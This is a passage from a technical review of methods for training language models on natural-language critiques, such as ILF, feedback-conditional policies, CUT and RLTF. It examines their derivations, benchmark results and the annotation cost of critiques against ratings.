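The three factors are the probability that the model writes the draft, the probability that a person responds with this critique, and the probability that the refining model turns the two into $y$. Sampling from $q$ is easy because it only requires carrying out the first three steps of ILF. But computing $q(y \mid x)$ for a particular refinement is infeasible, because it requires summing over every draft the model might write and every critique a person might give. The weights $p^*/q$ therefore can't be computed either.

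Scheurer and colleagues therefore assume that $q$ is constant across the refinements they sampled, on the grounds that good critiques make all of them about equally good. The unknown $q$ then drops out, and the normalized weights depend on quality alone:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha R(x,y_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\alpha R(x,y_j)\big)}.$$

Finally they let $\alpha$ go to infinity. All the weight moves to the best refinement, and the loss for each prompt becomes

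$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx -\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x).$$

Taken literally, the assumption about $q$ is false. If two refinements of 40 tokens differ by only 0.1 in average log-probability per token, one is $e^4 \approx 55$ times as likely as the other. Fortunately the last step makes the assumption unnecessary. With the true $q$ included, the ratio of two weights is

$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} = \exp\big(\alpha\,(R_i - R_j)\big)\,\frac{q_j}{q_i},$$

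which goes to infinity whenever refinement $i$ is the better one, whatever the two values of $q$ are. The assumption would only matter to someone who wanted to keep several refinements per prompt and weight them by quality.

Moderate values of $\alpha$ would not work, because this target, unlike the RLHF target, has no term for the original model to keep it close to fluent English. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $e^{519}$ strings of 48 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. If $R$ lies between 0 and 1, a perfect summary gets at most $e^{\alpha}$ times the weight of a nonsensical one, so $\alpha$ would have to be in the hundreds for the good summaries to outweigh the rest.

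A bigger gap between the theory and the method is that the method chooses the best of only five refinements. The target at infinite $\alpha$ is the best of all possible answers, and all five samples may be much worse. The scorer also measures something slightly different from quality. A refinement can address the critique but introduce a new factual error, and a scorer that checks only whether the critique was addressed may still rate it highly.

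An appendix to the study offers another derivation, which fits the repeated version of ILF better. It starts from the probability that the model's answer is good, and bounds it from below:

$$\log P(\text{good} \mid x) \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x,y)}{q(y \mid x)}.$$

The expectation-maximization algorithm raises the bound by alternately improving $q$ with the model fixed and improving the model with $q$ fixed. In ILF, collecting critiques and rewriting the drafts is meant to improve $q$, and finetuning on the rewrites improves the model. In the textbook algorithm, the probability on the left can never go down, but that guarantee requires an improvement in $q$ that ILF has no way to check. Scheurer and colleagues argue informally that a rewrite informed by a good critique should be better than its draft, but only experiments can support that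 claim.

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) state in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* that the objective is equivalent to supervised learning on the best refinements, and that critiques only make those refinements easier to get. That can still be a large advantage. With good and bad labels made from comparisons, no answer can become more than twice as likely as it was in the data. Similarly, when the best of $N$ refinements is picked, no refinement can become more than $N$ times as likely as it was under $q$. But $q$ depends on the critique, so an answer that the model would almost never have written unaided can become likely once someone has pointed out the mistake.

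### Results on Reddit summaries

For the main experiment, Scheurer and colleagues collected critiques of 5,000 drafts, generated five refinements of each, and finetuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the winners. They then tested on 698 new posts. Evaluators ranked summaries from several methods together with one that an annotator had written, and the win rate is the share of posts on which a method's summary ranked above the annotator's, with ties counting as half. There were two such evaluations:

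| Source of the summary | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001, which wrote the drafts | 22.5% | not included |
| GPT-3 finetuned on the drafts | 27.3% | not included |
| GPT-3 finetuned on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 finetuned with ILF | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Best of 64 from text-davinci-001, by reward model | above 31.3% | 45.1% |
| Best of 64 from the ILF model, by reward model | not included | 50.8% |

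ILF scored higher than every other kind of finetuning, and Scheurer and colleagues stress that it beat finetuning on human summaries. That ranking would be hard to defend on these numbers, because the standard errors are between 1.6 and 1.9 points.

 

The ILF model's win rate rose from 31.3% in the first evaluation to 36.0% in the second, even though both used the same summaries from the model, because different people ranked them against different alternatives. That shift is about twice ILF's 2.4-point lead in the first evaluation, and its lead in the second was only 0.6 points. The safer conclusion is that critique-guided rewrites were about as useful for training as summaries written by people.

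Even a draw is surprising, because evaluators preferred the human summaries to the drafts 83.2% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the chosen refinements. Scheurer and colleagues had also tuned the training settings on human summaries and reused them for ILF, which should have favored the human summaries if anything. They explain the result by arguing that refinements are easier for the model to imitate. Before any finetuning, GPT-3's average loss was 1.61 on the human summaries and 1.37 on the refinements, so the refinements were already closer to what it would write. Being easier to learn from may have made up for their lower quality.

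Finetuning GPT-3 on the drafts alone, without critiques or rewriting, still brought it to 27.3%, almost five points above the model that wrote the drafts. ILF gained 8.8 points over that model, so more than half of its gain was available without any human feedback. One possible reason is that the researchers capped summaries at 48 tokens and removed unfinished sentences, so a model trained on the trimmed drafts may have learned to finish within the limit.

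In the 2022 pilot study, Scheurer and colleagues measured their more impressive win rate, 51.0% from only 100 critiques, against summaries taken from Reddit. Evaluators in the later study preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit ones 72% of the time. The pilot's researchers also wrote the critiques and judged the results themselves, on just 100 test posts.

### Adding a reward model

The strongest system in the table uses both critiques and ratings. The ratings are used through the Yes/No reward model, which was trained on the annotators' 5,000 comparisons. At test time, a language model writes 64 summaries of a post and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Scheurer and colleagues used this best-of-64 method instead of full RLHF because it is simpler and often does about as well.

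When text-davinci-001 wrote the 64 summaries, the win rate was 45.1%, well above the 36.0% for ILF. When the ILF model wrote them, the win rate was 50.8%, so evaluators liked the results about as much as the annotators' own summaries.

It makes sense that critiques and comparisons would help more together than either does alone. A reward model trained on comparisons can only select from the summaries it is given. If good summaries are so rare that they seldom appear in 64 attempts, the reward model can't help, but finetuning on critique-guided rewrites can make them more common. The ILF model still produces many mediocre summaries and can't identify its best attempt, so it needs the reward model to select one.

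The experiment supports this account but does not quite prove it. The combined system learned from both 5,000 critiques and 5,000 comparisons, while the others learned from only one of the two. It also drew its 64 summaries from a finetuned model, and finetuning on plain drafts had already helped. Scheurer and colleagues do not report best-of-64 results for the model finetuned on drafts or the one finetuned on human summaries, and one of those results would be needed to tell how much of the extra 5.7 points came from the critiques.

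Best-of-64 also uses much more compute per request than ILF. The ILF model writes one summary of at most 48 tokens. Best-of-64 can generate more than 3,000 tokens, and the reward model then has to read the post with each of the 64 candidates. Because best-of-64 gets 64 attempts and ILF gets one, the nine-point gap doesn't show that comparisons teach a model more than critiques do.

Comparisons could also help earlier, when choosing which refinement to train on, without adding computation when the finetuned model is used. On a set of 200 posts, the reward model's choice among five refinements beat a random choice 63.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the untrained scorer's choice. The main experiment used the untrained scorer. Using the reward model instead might well have produced a better finetuned model, but the results don't include that version of ILF.

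### Did the critiques do the work?

A language model asked to improve a summary may improve it whether or not anyone has explained what is wrong. Scheurer and colleagues tested for this on 500 posts by leaving the critique out of the refining model's instructions. They asked evaluators how the rewrites compared with the drafts, and separately whether each rewrite dealt with the most important point in the critique:

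| Version | Preferred to the draft | Deals with the main point |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite without the critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Rewrite with the critique, chosen at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Rewrite with the critique, chosen by the scorer | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Human summary | 83.2% | 74.0% |

A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement, so asking for a better summary alone added 9.4 points. Showing the model the critique added 4.5, and selection added another 5.2. The 4.5-point gain is suggestive at best, because each figure has a standard error of about two points. The critique's effect is much clearer in the right-hand column, where it raised the share of rewrites that dealt with the main point by almost 19 points. This shows that the refining model was using the critique.

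The large effect on the complaint may have had only a small effect on overall preference because the model introduced new faults while fixing the old one, or because the fault that one annotator considered most important didn't matter much to the evaluators. Either explanation would point to a weakness in critiques limited to a single point. The rewrites without critiques may also have already made the easiest improvements, such as adding more detail.

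Length probably contributed to the results. Most critiques concerned missing information, and the drafts averaged 29 tokens while the annotators' summaries averaged 41. When Scheurer and colleagues compared ways of choosing among the five refinements, choosing the longest beat choosing at random 65.0% of the time, a higher rate than that of the scorer they went on to use. They avoided the length rule because it works only for this kind of task. But if longer summaries were generally better, the added length may explain some of the improvement credited to the critiques.

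The 5.2 points from selection are harder to attribute because the scorer's input also included the critique, so part of the scorer's contribution comes from the annotator. The missing comparison is a scorer picking the best of five rewrites made without a critique. The human summaries' 74.0% also needs careful interpretation. Scheurer and colleagues point out that the annotators weren't given the critique when they wrote these summaries, but each annotator had written the critique only a few minutes earlier. Their ideal summaries were unlikely to repeat often the fault they had just criticized.

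The critique made a bigger difference in the pilot. Rewrites made without a critique were no better than the drafts, beating them 50.3% of the time, while rewrites made with one beat them 60.5% of the time, or 67.0% after selection. The researchers wrote those critiques themselves and usually described what the summary should include, so the pilot may show how much a critique can help under favorable conditions.

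The evidence on summaries shows that critiques somewhat improve the training examples, and that finetuning on the improved examples gives a somewhat better model than finetuning on the drafts. No experiment has compared finetuning on rewrites made with critiques to finetuning on rewrites made without them, so it is unknown how much of the model's improvement depends on the critiques.

### Programs and the unit-test filter

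Programming is a cleaner test of the method because a computer can check the answers. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) applied ILF to CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, using a collection of beginner-level exercises called Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP). Each exercise comes with three unit tests, which run the program on particular inputs and check whether it returns the correct results.

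One exercise asks for the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list. CodeGen's program sorted the list and added up the first three entries. This works for the exercise's example, where every number is positive, but not for a list with negative numbers. A failed test would have shown only that the program was wrong, but the annotator explained that it takes the three smallest numbers of any kind and should ignore zero and negatives. The repair added one line that removes zero and negative numbers before sorting.

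Chen and colleagues used unit tests to filter the data. They asked for critiques only on exercises where all 30 of CodeGen's attempts had failed, and they kept only refinements that passed every test. In the derivation, this amounts to a quality score $R$ of 0 or 1 and a proposal distribution that gives no probability to programs that fail. The summarization study used a less dependable filter, a scorer that did only slightly better than chance.

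At first, only 2% of CodeGen's critique-guided repairs passed the tests, so Chen and colleagues trained a separate copy of it as the refining model, using 44 examples in which a person had written both the critique and the repair. The refining model's repairs passed 19% of the time, so without the tests as a filter, about four in five finetuning examples would have been wrong. With 30 attempts per exercise, the model found at least one correct program for 61% of the 128 remaining exercises, which left 78 programs for finetuning.

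Chen and colleagues report the results as pass@1, the probability that a single attempt passes all the tests, on 100 other exercises:

| Training data | pass@1 | At least one of ten attempts passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference programs from MBPP | 22% | 63% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% | 68% |
| ILF refinements | 36% | 68% |

Ten points is a large gain from 78 short programs. The 2024 paper describes it as a rise from 22% to 36%, but 22% is the score after finetuning on the reference programs, which made the model worse. The three-point lead over human repairs is too small to mean much on 100 exercises. As with the summaries, Chen and colleagues suspect that the reference programs lowered the score because some of them were unlike anything CodeGen would write, while the repairs stayed close to its own attempts.

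This experiment also best illustrates what a critique can add to a pass-or-fail signal. None of the 30 original attempts had passed the unit tests, so the tests alone could not have produced any training data for these exercises. Using the critiques, the trained refining model produced correct programs for most of them. The critiques can't be given all the credit, because the refining model had also learned from 44 human repairs, and the main experiments don't include a version of it that works without critiques.

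Few tasks come with a filter that can tell which rewrites improved. Chen and colleagues had to design one scorer for programs and another for summaries, and they list this among the limits of ILF, along with the short outputs of both tasks. Someone would have to find such a filter before using ILF on long reports or legal arguments.

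## What other ways are there to train on the words of a critique?

In ILF, a critique is useful only if a refining model can use it to write a better answer and a scorer can recognize the improvement. Other methods include the critique's words in training, either in the prompt, as Chain of Hindsight does with its labels, or in the loss. A language model wrote the critiques in most of these experiments, so the results are better evidence about the training methods than about the value of human critiques.

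### Putting the critique in the prompt

The most obvious approach is to keep the idea of Chain of Hindsight but use a real critique in place of the template. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo and colleagues do this with one answer at a time and call the result a feedback-conditional policy (FCP). ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here is a language model writing answers.) The model reads a critique $c$ and a prompt $x$, and learns to write the answer $y$ that received the critique:

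$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FCP}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, c).$$

For the short summary about the ended relationship, the training text might begin with the critique "accurate, but leaves out the request for dating advice", followed by the post and then the summary. The critique then describes the answer that follows. After training, the user supplies a comment such as "accurate and clear" to ask for an answer that would earn it.

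Very good answers may be so rare that the data contain hardly any unreserved praise. Luo and colleagues expect the model's knowledge of language to help. They compare the model to an image generator, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean because it was trained on images of bananas and of surfing separately. A model trained on some answers described as correct but redundant, and others described as compact but full of typos, might be able to write one that is both correct and compact. Labels of "good" and "bad" couldn't support this, because they don't show which virtues an answer has.

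The probability argument about labels carries over to critiques. Let $p_0$ be the original model and $h(c \mid x,y)$ the probability that the critic responds to answer $y$ with comment $c$. A perfect learner would write $y$ with probability

$$p(y \mid x,c) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\,h(c \mid x,y)}{P(c \mid x)} \;\le\; \frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{P(c \mid x)},$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is how often the critic makes that comment about the original model's answers. With good and bad labels, the limit was a factor of two. If only one answer in fifty earns a certain kind of praise, asking for that praise can make an answer up to fifty times as likely. But the model will then have few examples of the praise to learn from, and will have to rely on what it already knows about the words.

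The offline stage of FCP uses a fixed set of answers. In the online stage, the model writes new answers with praise in the prompt, and the critic comments on them. That comment replaces the praise in the prompt when the model trains on the answer. If the praise was "correct and clear" but the answer was muddled, the model learns from it as an example of a muddled answer.

Repeating this has a much stronger effect than the offline stage alone. Suppose the prompt always contains the same praise $c^+$ and the model fits its data perfectly each time. Every round multiplies the probability of an answer by $h$ once more, so after $t$ online rounds

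$$p_t(y \mid x,c^+) \;\propto\; p_0(y \mid x)\,h(c^+ \mid x,y)^{\,t+1}.$$

This is the RLHF target with $\log h$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/(t+1)$. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start, and one earns the praise 80% of the time and the other 40%. The first is then twice as likely as the second after the offline stage, and 64 times as likely after five online rounds.

Luo and colleagues tested FCP on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the critic. Their main competitor was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The figures are average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and three of general reasoning:

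| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Finetuning on correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| FCP, offline stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Finetuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| FCP, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

FCP and the best GRPO runs perform almost equally well. The comparison is fairer than most because GPT-5-nano produced both the comments for FCP and the scores for GRPO in response to the same instructions. The result suggests that the comments added little to the scores, perhaps because most of these problems have a single right answer, so a score leaves out less information than it would for an essay. Luo and colleagues chose reasoning tasks because scalar rewards work so well there.

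The phrase "without scalar rewards" in the title describes the loss, which contains no scores, but the researchers did use scores to select data. For the offline stage, they sampled eight answers to each problem, dropped problems where all eight were right or all eight wrong, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer to each of the rest. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

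Still, the model learned what the comments meant. On a set of 500 competition problems, it got 68.5% right with a fully positive comment in the prompt and 17.1% with a fully negative one. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of answers contained code, compared with 22.7% under the positive comment. A model that trains on bad answers needs to distinguish them from good ones, which models trained with Chain of Hindsight apparently failed to do in some tests.

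The online stage can also amplify the wrong part of a comment. When the praise included conciseness, answers got shorter each round and training became unstable, so Luo and colleagues removed comments about length. This is unsurprising given the exponent $t+1$, since each round favors the praised qualities whether or not they help solve the problem.

### Several methods on the same critiques

FCP and ILF used different models, tasks and critics, so their results can't show which makes better use of a critique. *Reasons to Reject?* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) compared methods using the same prompts, answers and written judgments. It used 1,317 judgments from the Shepherd dataset for general instructions and 10,827 for summaries. People presumably wrote these judgments, since the paper describes its judgments as coming from humans or GPT-4, and GPT-4 wrote the ones for later experiments.

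Four existing approaches have been adapted to train on the words of a critique. Hindsight puts the critique before the answer, much like the offline stage of FCP. Forward prediction trains the model to write the answer and then the critique. In the adapted version of ILF, the model being trained also rewrites the answer, and no scorer chooses among several rewrites. A variant of ILF uses DPO to make the rewrite more likely relative to the original answer.

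Xu and colleagues also introduced a method of their own, Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT), which tries to find the words that a critique is about. The model reads a flawed answer twice, once with the real criticism $c^-$ in the prompt and once with invented praise $c^+$. In both cases the prompt asks for a response that matches the judgment. A mistake fits the criticism better than the praise, so the model should find it more probable when the criticism is there. In the paper's illustration, an answer contains a capitalization error, and the criticism sharply raises the probability of the lowercase "a" exactly where the error occurs. CUT flags token $y_t$ if

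$$p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c^-) \;>\; \lambda\, p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c^+),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it and $\lambda$ is 1.1 or 1.2. Training raises the probability of unflagged tokens as usual. For a flagged token the loss is instead

$$-\,w_t \log\!\big(1 - p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\big),$$

which pushes its probability down. The weight $w_t$ grows with the token's probability under the criticism. (A further term trains the model to write the flawed answer when the criticism is in the prompt, and satisfactory answers when it isn't.)

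In the original Chain of Hindsight experiments, unlikelihood training lowered the probability of entire rejected summaries and did badly. CUT applies the same penalty to a few selected words. The selection was essential, because training didn't converge when Xu and colleagues applied the penalty to every token of a flawed answer.

The experiments used LLaMA2-13B and its chat version, which Meta had already finetuned to follow instructions. For general instructions, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Summaries were scored with ROUGE.

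| Method | Instructions, base model | Instructions, chat model | Summaries, base model | Summaries, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 1.9% | 81.1% | 10.9 | 23.4 |
| Forward prediction | 7.1% | 33.2% | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| Hindsight | 10.2% | 36.7% | 35.3 | 37.5 |
| ILF | 4.0% | 79.3% | 25.4 | 34.7 |
| ILF with DPO | 3.1% | 83.2% | 10.8 | 28.2 |
| CUT | 61.1% | 90.7% | 39.9 | 40.1 |

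CUT's lead on instructions is very large, but the data put Hindsight at a serious disadvantage. According to a note to one of the paper's tables, the Shepherd examples included no satisfactory answers, so Hindsight had only flawed answers to imitate and no examples of praise to learn from. On summaries, where the data did include satisfactory answers, it raised the chat model's score from 23.4 to 37.5. The drop from 81.1% to 36.7% on instructions is evidence against training on criticized answers alone. It is much weaker evidence about FCP, whose data contained as many correct answers as incorrect ones.

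ILF's results depend on the refining model. The base version of LLaMA2 had not been trained to follow instructions, so it was poorly equipped to rewrite an answer according to a judgment. With the chat version, ILF roughly preserved the model's performance, and the DPO variant improved it slightly. These results don't show what ILF could do with a capable refining model and a good filter.

On summaries, CUT beat forward prediction by less than two ROUGE points. One possible reason the margin was small is that CUT, like error spans, has trouble with omissions. When a summary leaves something out, the only token CUT could flag is perhaps the one that ends the summary too soon.

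Xu and colleagues also compared CUT with DPO, to see whether judgments are better than ratings. They took 1,000 instructions with four answers each from UltraFeedback, a dataset with both scores and comments from GPT-4. CUT did poorly with the original comments, which tended to praise the answers, so they had GPT-4 write new ones that pointed out mistakes. With the new comments, CUT beat DPO, which used the original scores, by 37.5 and 23.0 points on the two models they tried. But only CUT got feedback made to suit it, and Xu and colleagues themselves say that a fair comparison is hard.

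GPT-4 wrote the comments that CUT learned from and also judged this comparison. Like most such judges, it tends to favor long answers. As an example of CUT's greater specificity, the paper gives two answers to a question about how US states got their names. The DPO model answered in a short paragraph and the CUT model in a long numbered list. The list wrongly says that "Wyoming" comes from a Dakota word for "extended meadow", when the name comes from the Delaware language.

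*Text2Grad* (2025) connects a critique to particular words by converting it into rewards for spans of the answer, which then guide reinforcement learning. The paper reports better results on summarization, programming and question answering than PPO with scalar rewards. Song and colleagues object that this turns the text back into numbers. That's true, but several numbers attached to the right spans still carry more information than one number for the whole answer. The conversion loses the most information when the critique explains how to fix a mistake, because a negative reward on a span can only discourage the words already there.

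### Training the first attempt on the second

Adding critiques to training can teach a model to use them very well without improving its unaided answers. Song and colleagues found this when they added critiques to GRPO, using Llama-3.1-8B as the learner and Qwen3-235B, which has almost 30 times as many parameters, as the critic. The learner attempted a problem, read the critic's comments and tried again, and both attempts counted toward its reward. On puzzles about the shortest path through a grid, the trained model solved 38.4% on its first attempt, about the same as the 38.5% reached by GRPO without critiques, and 83.6% on its second.

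This is a problem if people want a good answer right away and have no critic at hand. Song and colleagues therefore developed two methods for what they call reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF), both designed to improve the first attempt. One of them, RLTF-SD, uses self-distillation, which means that the model learns to imitate its own output from a situation where it had more information. The model writes a first attempt $y_0$, reads a critique and writes a second attempt $y_1$. Training then changes the probability of $y_1$ as a response to the original prompt alone, in the direction

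$$A(y_1)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x).$$

The number $A$ is positive if the second attempt deserves imitation and negative if the model should avoid it.

RLTF-SD resembles ILF, which uses only successful rewrites, but RLTF-SD can also learn from failed ones and takes new attempts from the model as training proceeds. When Song and colleagues trained only on the correct second attempts in the same setup, the results were worse.

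How they compute $A$ makes a surprising difference. GRPO would subtract the average reward of the group, so with second attempts by $N$ copies of the model it would be natural to use the average of those. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right and, thanks to the critiques, all eight second attempts are right. Every second attempt then equals the average, $A$ is zero, and the model learns nothing from eight successful corrections. If each second attempt has a 95% chance of success, this happens in about two thirds of groups ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$). Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the first attempts instead:

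$$A(y_1) = R(x,y_1) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x,y_0^{(i)}).$$

In the example, $A$ is now $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ for each correct second attempt. It falls to zero only once the model gets the problem right without help.

Because the second attempts come from a model that has read the critique, training on them in theory requires importance weights, as in ILF's derivation. This time the researchers could compute the weights, but on problems from a high school mathematics contest (AIME) the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities was 142, or a factor of about $10^{62}$. With weights that large, a single answer can dominate the batch. The researchers tried limiting the weights and eventually dropped them, accepting that the updates no longer exactly follow the stated objective.

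The table shows accuracy on the first attempt, except for the two writing benchmarks, where it shows scores out of ten given by language models. Where a test has two training sets, the table shows the results for the harder set.

| Task | No training | GRPO, rewards only | GRPO with critiques | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Distances in a grid of 0s and 1s | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
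| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Stories (LitBench) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| Varied writing (WritingBench) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are large on puzzles but less than half a question out of 30 on AIME. WritingBench is the tougher writing test because it also includes business and academic tasks, and the models had trained only on stories.

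GRPO with rewards only is a weak baseline for these methods because it had no access to the huge critic. GRPO with critiques is a fairer baseline because it received the same kind of comments as well as the rewards. The difference between GRPO with critiques and RLTF-SD shows that the training method matters, but doesn't by itself show how much the words of the critique matter.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a related approach. According to Song and colleagues, the method gets text feedback from sources such as a program interpreter's error messages, and it doesn't directly optimize a reward. Unlike a person's critique of an essay, error messages have the advantage of usually still being available when someone uses the finished model.

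### Predicting the critique

The other RLTF method, RLTF-FM, uses feedback modeling. The model learns to predict what the critic will write about an answer, which adds the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = -\log p_\theta(c \mid x, y)$$

to ordinary reinforcement learning. It reverses FCP, where the critique comes first and the model has to produce the answer. Training leaves the answer $y$ as it is in this part of the loss, so the model can't lower the loss by writing answers whose critiques are easy to predict.

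Training a model to write critiques may not help it solve problems, since the two skills are different. Earlier results were discouraging. Forward prediction cut the LLaMA2 chat model's score on instructions from 81.1% to 33.2%, although that method also trained the model to write the flawed answers. Luo and colleagues tried critique finetuning, which teaches a model to write critiques of given answers, on the same GPT-5-nano feedback they used for FCP. Average math accuracy fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. They attribute the drop to the coarse feedback and note that the method can work well with detailed, high-quality critiques.

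RLTF-FM avoids this outcome, probably because predicting the critique is only a side task. The reward still trains the model toward correct answers, and the critique gives it something to learn from when an attempt fails. RLTF-FM beat RLTF-SD on the puzzles and on MATH500, but RLTF-SD did better on both writing benchmarks. Song and colleagues suggest that feedback in mathematics and reasoning is easier to predict because it is "more subjective", which must be a slip for "more objective".

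A model trained this way can also criticize its own answers and try again. This helped on logic puzzles and mathematics, but the improvement leveled off after a few rounds.

### A critique against one fixed sentence

A smaller experiment in the RLTF study is the most relevant to the choice between critiques and templates. Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a single sentence, "Your previous answer was correct" or "Your previous answer was incorrect", and kept the rest of the method. This is a feedback template in the Chain of Hindsight sense, though it is filled in using an automatic check of the answer rather than a person's rating.

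With RLTF-SD, full critiques did better than the template on both logic puzzles and mathematics. They also did better with GRPO, except on the first attempt at logic puzzles, where the kind of feedback made little difference. This fits the earlier result that GRPO carries little of a critique's benefit over to the first attempt. The words of a critique can therefore matter a great deal, but only if the training method uses them.

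The critic was so much stronger than the learner that its critique could give away the solution. In one of the paper's examples, the learner claims that no path through the grid exists. The critic explains the mistake but also lists the cells of a valid path to the destination, and the learner's second attempt follows it. In another, the learner makes an addition error in a problem about sums of cubes, and the critic states the correct sum. Song and colleagues don't compare against a model finetuned on the critic's own solutions, so it's hard to say how much of the gain comes from criticism and how much from copying.

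In a third example, the critic does not reveal the answer. The puzzle involves five people who each either always lie or always tell the truth, and the critic points out circular reasoning and suggests testing assumptions for contradictions. The second attempt gets all five right, but its fourteen steps mostly describe what one could do and never derive the answer. There are only 32 possible answers, so the success may be partly luck. RLTF-SD still rewards the whole text because the reward depends only on the final answer.

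A template can also contain more than a verdict if a program can detect what went wrong. In *Is Feedback All You Need?*, McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023) trained agents to move around a simple grid world. Rules and templates produced comments on which part of a task an agent had just completed, or why an action had failed. Agents trained with these comments in their input generalized better to unfamiliar situations than agents that had only rewards or instructions. They could benefit even when the comments were absent after training.

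*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to train control systems for tasks such as parking a car or inserting a peg. A program measures things like the distance to an object and assembles a comment from stock phrases about progress, the quality of the action and the correction needed. The researchers preferred this to comments from people or language models because it was cheaper and more consistent. The comments are as formulaic as those in Chain of Hindsight, but the program chooses each phrase based on facts about the action rather than an overall rating. This works for a robot arm because the relevant facts are easy to measure, but nobody has an equivalent list of measurements for a summary or an argument.

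### When can words provably save trials?

A combination lock shows how large the advantage of text can be in principle. If the code has $n$ digits and the only feedback is whether the lock opens, finding the code takes $10^n$ attempts in the worst case. If a critic also identifies the first wrong digit after each failed attempt, the learner can change that digit and try again. It makes at most nine wrong guesses per digit, so it needs at most $9n+1$ attempts. For a four-digit code, this is 37 attempts instead of 10,000. If the critic gives the whole code after the first failed attempt, the learner needs only two.

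The advantage depends on the critic being right and the learner understanding the comment. It must also be possible to fix one fault without creating another, which is true of the lock but often not of summaries. Finally, the comment has to contain information that a reward wouldn't. "That's not the code" doesn't, so the learner could still need all 10,000 attempts.

Yang and colleagues formalize that last condition by requiring that the comments on two actions in the same situation differ whenever the actions differ in relevant ways. A critic who writes "needs work" about everything would fail this requirement. They prove that if the requirement is met and performance depends linearly on a set of known features, a policy whose actions earn nearly the same comments as an expert's must perform nearly as well. Song and colleagues also cite *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable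 Guarantees* (2025) as showing a theoretical benefit of text feedback.

Song and colleagues prove a limit on learning from rewards. If a model solves a problem with probability $\varepsilon$, it needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to reliably estimate even one component of the direction in which to change its parameters. On the task with grids of 0s and 1s, the untrained model succeeded about once in 1,000 attempts. Each batch contained 256 first attempts, so if successes were spread evenly, about three out of four batches at the start would contain no success ($0.999^{256} \approx 0.77$). A critique can provide useful information about each of those failures.

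Song and colleagues also give a theorem about why predicting critiques helps. Rare rewards provide almost no signal for some changes to a model's internal representations, and the theorem shows that feedback modeling can still produce those changes. It covers only the beginning of training, when the answers still come from the original model, and it assumes that the critiques vary enough to provide information about these changes. They acknowledge that it doesn't prove the changes improve the answers. Its assumptions don't require the critic to be right, so a consistently wrong critic could change the model just as much.

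*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) deals with unreliable information more directly. It treats learning as a search for hidden requirements, as in the game Mastermind, where a player works out a secret code from clues about each guess. Its method, TRACE, extracts a possible requirement from a comment but tests it before relying on it. In the lock example, TRACE would not rule out a digit forever because of one comment. On a movie recommendation task, a version of TRACE found a suitable answer within 20 attempts in 73% of cases, compared with 42% for the best of the other prompting methods tested. TRACE also held up better than simply accumulating requirements when the researchers deliberately corrupted some of them, provided that it had a reliable way to detect the false ones.

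## What does a critique cost compared with a rating?

A critique takes longer to produce than a rating, but how much longer depends on the task. The most direct evidence comes from Scheurer and colleagues, who timed their annotators on a development set of 200 Reddit posts. The last column of the table shows how much of each task people could finish, at these speeds, in the 253 hours that 5,000 critiques would take:

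| Task | Average time | Amount in 253 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two summaries | 61.5 seconds | about 14,800 |
| Writing a critique | 182.5 seconds | 5,000 |
| Writing an ideal summary | 195.5 seconds | about 4,700 |

The averages exclude times under 20 seconds or over seven minutes. The lower limit removes quick clicks, which are most likely in comparisons. The upper limit removes slow work, which is most likely in writing, although some of the slow cases were presumably breaks. The real gap between comparisons and critiques was therefore probably somewhat larger than the table shows.

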